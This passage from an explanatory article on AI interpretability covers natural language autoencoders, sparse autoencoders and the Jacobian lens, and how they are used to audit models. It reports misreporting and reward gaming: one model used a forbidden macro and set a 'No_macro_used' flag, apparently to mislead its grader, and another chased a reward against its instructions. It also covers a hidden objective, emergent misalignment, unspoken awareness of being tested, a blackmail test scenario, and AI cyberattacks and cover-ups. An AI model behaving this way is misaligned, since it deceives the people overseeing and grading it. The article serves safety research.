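NLAs also invent details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The training objective helps explain such errors. A wrong chronicle from the right dynasty still indicates the subject, so it worsens the reconstruction only slightly. Deleting true claims from descriptions damaged the reconstructions most, followed by deleting false but related claims, then unrelated ones.

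Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. But the researchers could check only claims about the text. Claims about what the model intends could contain the same kind of error, and there is no passage to check them against.

### A second attempt at the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the 2025 game to test NLAs. They trained an NLA and an SAE on ordinary text without the invented documents, and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent found the hidden objective in 12 to 15% of runs when it had the NLA but no training data. Without the NLA, it found it in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

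In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. It found the behaviour described in some of them as an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

This is the clearest success for exploratory search in a test with a known answer, but the comparison favoured the NLA in one respect. Its two halves started as copies of the altered model, which had learned the contents of the invented documents. Some of the NLA's output may therefore have come from what those copies had learned rather than from the activation. An auditor would still find such a clue useful, but it would be weaker evidence about what the model was representing at that moment.

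The researchers also knew where to look, because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias at the layer where they trained both tools. The text produced by NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the underlying objective. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers.

Searching the training data was still a strong alternative. When the agent could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it spent most of its time on the later stages, where it expected the problem to be, and the NLA helped. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test.

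### The persona feature

The best-known exploratory find in a real model concerns emergent misalignment. In early 2025, researchers discovered that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This was surprising, and the behaviour alone didn't explain why it happened.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause by using an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful training. They found latents whose activity had risen, then steered the model with them to see which affected its behaviour. The most influential latent was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original model give harmful answers, and suppressing it made the retrained models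 behave better.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a version of the comparison that removes an obvious confound. For each latent *i* it calculates:

Δᵢ = average activity in the misaligned model − average activity in a reference model

The reference model has been trained on harmless data about the same subject. Suppose the harmful data is bad medical advice. A latent for medicine might average 0.9 in the misaligned model and 0.8 in the reference model, a difference of 0.1. A latent for villains might average 0.5 and 0.1, a difference of 0.4. Comparing the misaligned model with the original model, before either training, could have put medicine at the top of the list. The researchers keep the 200 latents with the largest increases for each subject, favour those that recur across subjects, and then select some by reading their descriptions. Researchers'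 expectations can influence that last step, especially now that they expect to find a persona.

The harmful behaviour was already known, so the search resembled a genome-wide study. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues used a simpler method, subtracting average activations, to find a direction that controls the behaviour. They found that separately trained misaligned models had nearly the same direction. The SAE added a clue to the direction's meaning by showing which ordinary texts activated the latent.

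Other groups have since supported the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the persona representation before training any misaligned model and compared its effects with those of matched random controls. This makes it less likely that "persona" is just a convenient description of a model that is already misaligned.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

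Anthropic has used several methods to measure whether its models recognise a safety test without mentioning it. The concept was already known because models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test, but it was unclear how often they suspected one without saying so.

A targeted probe, such as the one that gave 8 to 17% for Claude Mythos Preview, takes the least work to measure this. SAEs had earlier given a less direct clue. In its 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for latents that had become more active on safety tests during training, and some of these latents concerned fake or suspicious content. A researcher looking only for "this is a test" might not have collected examples of suspicious content.

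NLAs also describe the suspicion in words. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but the NLA described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured this for Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description at each, and counted a response as test-aware if any of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these ten, the model never said it suspected a test. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations with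 users.

These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If an NLA wrongly mentioned a test in only one description out of 1,000, about 5% of responses would count as aware, because each response gets 50 descriptions and one mention is enough. The measure can also reflect the topic rather than the model's beliefs. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and in both, people were discussing how to design evaluations. On the blackmail test, the measure found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because the randomly chosen tokens mostly missed the relevant passage.

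Comparisons between conditions are more informative than the absolute figures. The NLA measure rose on all six evaluations the researchers tried when they steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and fell when they steered it the other way. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The steering vectors came from a targeted method, so a targeted and an exploratory method gave consistent results, but the same company built both.

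Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a probe could also detect unspoken awareness, but they see an advantage for NLAs over methods that rely on a direct question. Asking an activation oracle whether the model thinks it is being tested suggests an answer. When the researchers trained their own oracles, rewording the question was enough to move the scores by up to about ten points.

### From odd behaviour to its cause

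NLAs were most useful when the auditors had a strange transcript they couldn't explain. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model were representing the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples in the data.

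This result is convincing because the faulty data exists independently of the NLA. A search for training examples with the question and answer in different languages would also have found it, but someone would first have had to think of that explanation.

The evidence is weaker in a case involving Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros (a kind of programming shortcut), but it used one and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead whoever graded the work. Anyone who read the program could see that it used a macro, so the NLA contributed only the suggested motive.

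The researchers tested a similar motive in Opus 4.6. They asked for an odd number, but the instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector, which supports the NLA's description of that model in that setting. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

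### A lens with a fixed vocabulary

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lies between targeted and exploratory search. Researchers supply no labelled examples, but the possible answers are fixed in advance because the lens has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary.

To find these directions, the researchers measure how a small change to an activation would alter the model's final activations at the same position and later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

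J = average of (change in a final activation / change in the activation at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing a word gives a score for every token. Suppose that, on average, raising the first number in an activation by 1 raises the score for "fake" by 2, and raising the second number by 1 raises the score for "recipe" by 1. The activation (3, 1) then scores 6 for "fake" and 1 for "recipe", so "fake" ranks first. Averaging across texts matters because in any single text, a change might raise a word's score for reasons specific to that text.

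The logit lens, an older method, skips J and treats the activation as if it had already reached the last layer. It was among the *AuditBench* tools that gave little benefit.

In safety tests, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" that did not appear in the model's answers. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing the representations of these words sometimes led to harmful behaviour not otherwise seen. In a model trained to exploit reward models, the words included "reward" and "bias". In another, trained to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". The researchers already knew what was wrong with both models, so these results don't show whether an auditor without that knowledge would have picked out the same words from the lens's long lists.

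The fixed vocabulary avoids a problem with SAEs, whose dictionaries change between training runs. But it also limits the search, much as a genotyping chip limits a genome-wide study to the variants it can track. The basic lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. At any moment, only a few of its directions are strongly active, and together they capture a small part of what the model represents.

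A model can also use information that the lens doesn't reach. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers used the lens to alter Claude's representation of Spanish. Claude's answer to a question changed to "Victor Hugo", but it could still continue a passage in good Spanish. The lens might also miss a harmful habit that worked as automatically as grammar.

Outside tests have given mixed results. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, but notes that it finds what a model represents, not how the model computes it. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the smallest GPT-2 model and at 22 of 23 layers of the next size up. Those models are tiny and date from 2019, so the result may not apply to Claude, but it does count against assuming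 that the lens works on every model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026 that some text positions had added a lot of noise to the average. Their improved version largely discards these positions and more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given SAEs lower priority in March 2025. On 1 December that year, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced a broader change. The team would no longer aim mainly to reverse-engineer models completely, and would work directly on problems that matter for safety. They gave three main reasons:

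- Models had become far more capable, so researchers could now study questions that had once been out of reach.
- Progress towards complete reverse-engineering had been disappointing, both in their own work and in that of others.
- Most existing techniques struggled with large models that act as agents and reason at length.

They also wanted tasks with measurable results, to make it harder for researchers to fool themselves. Their examples include finding a test model's hidden goal and stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data. Researchers can compare SAEs, probes and well-written prompts on such tasks.

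Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly tried to break models into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

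Lindsey's reasons have more to do with changes in the models than with disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers may therefore catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In such cases, investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted.

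Monitoring and investigation favour different methods. Monitoring has to use little enough compute to run constantly, and an NLA would generate about five million tokens to describe a 10,000-token transcript. A probe takes almost no compute to run, but someone has to name the behaviour first. An investigation covers far less text and often begins without a good hypothesis, so a slow exploratory method can be worth using.
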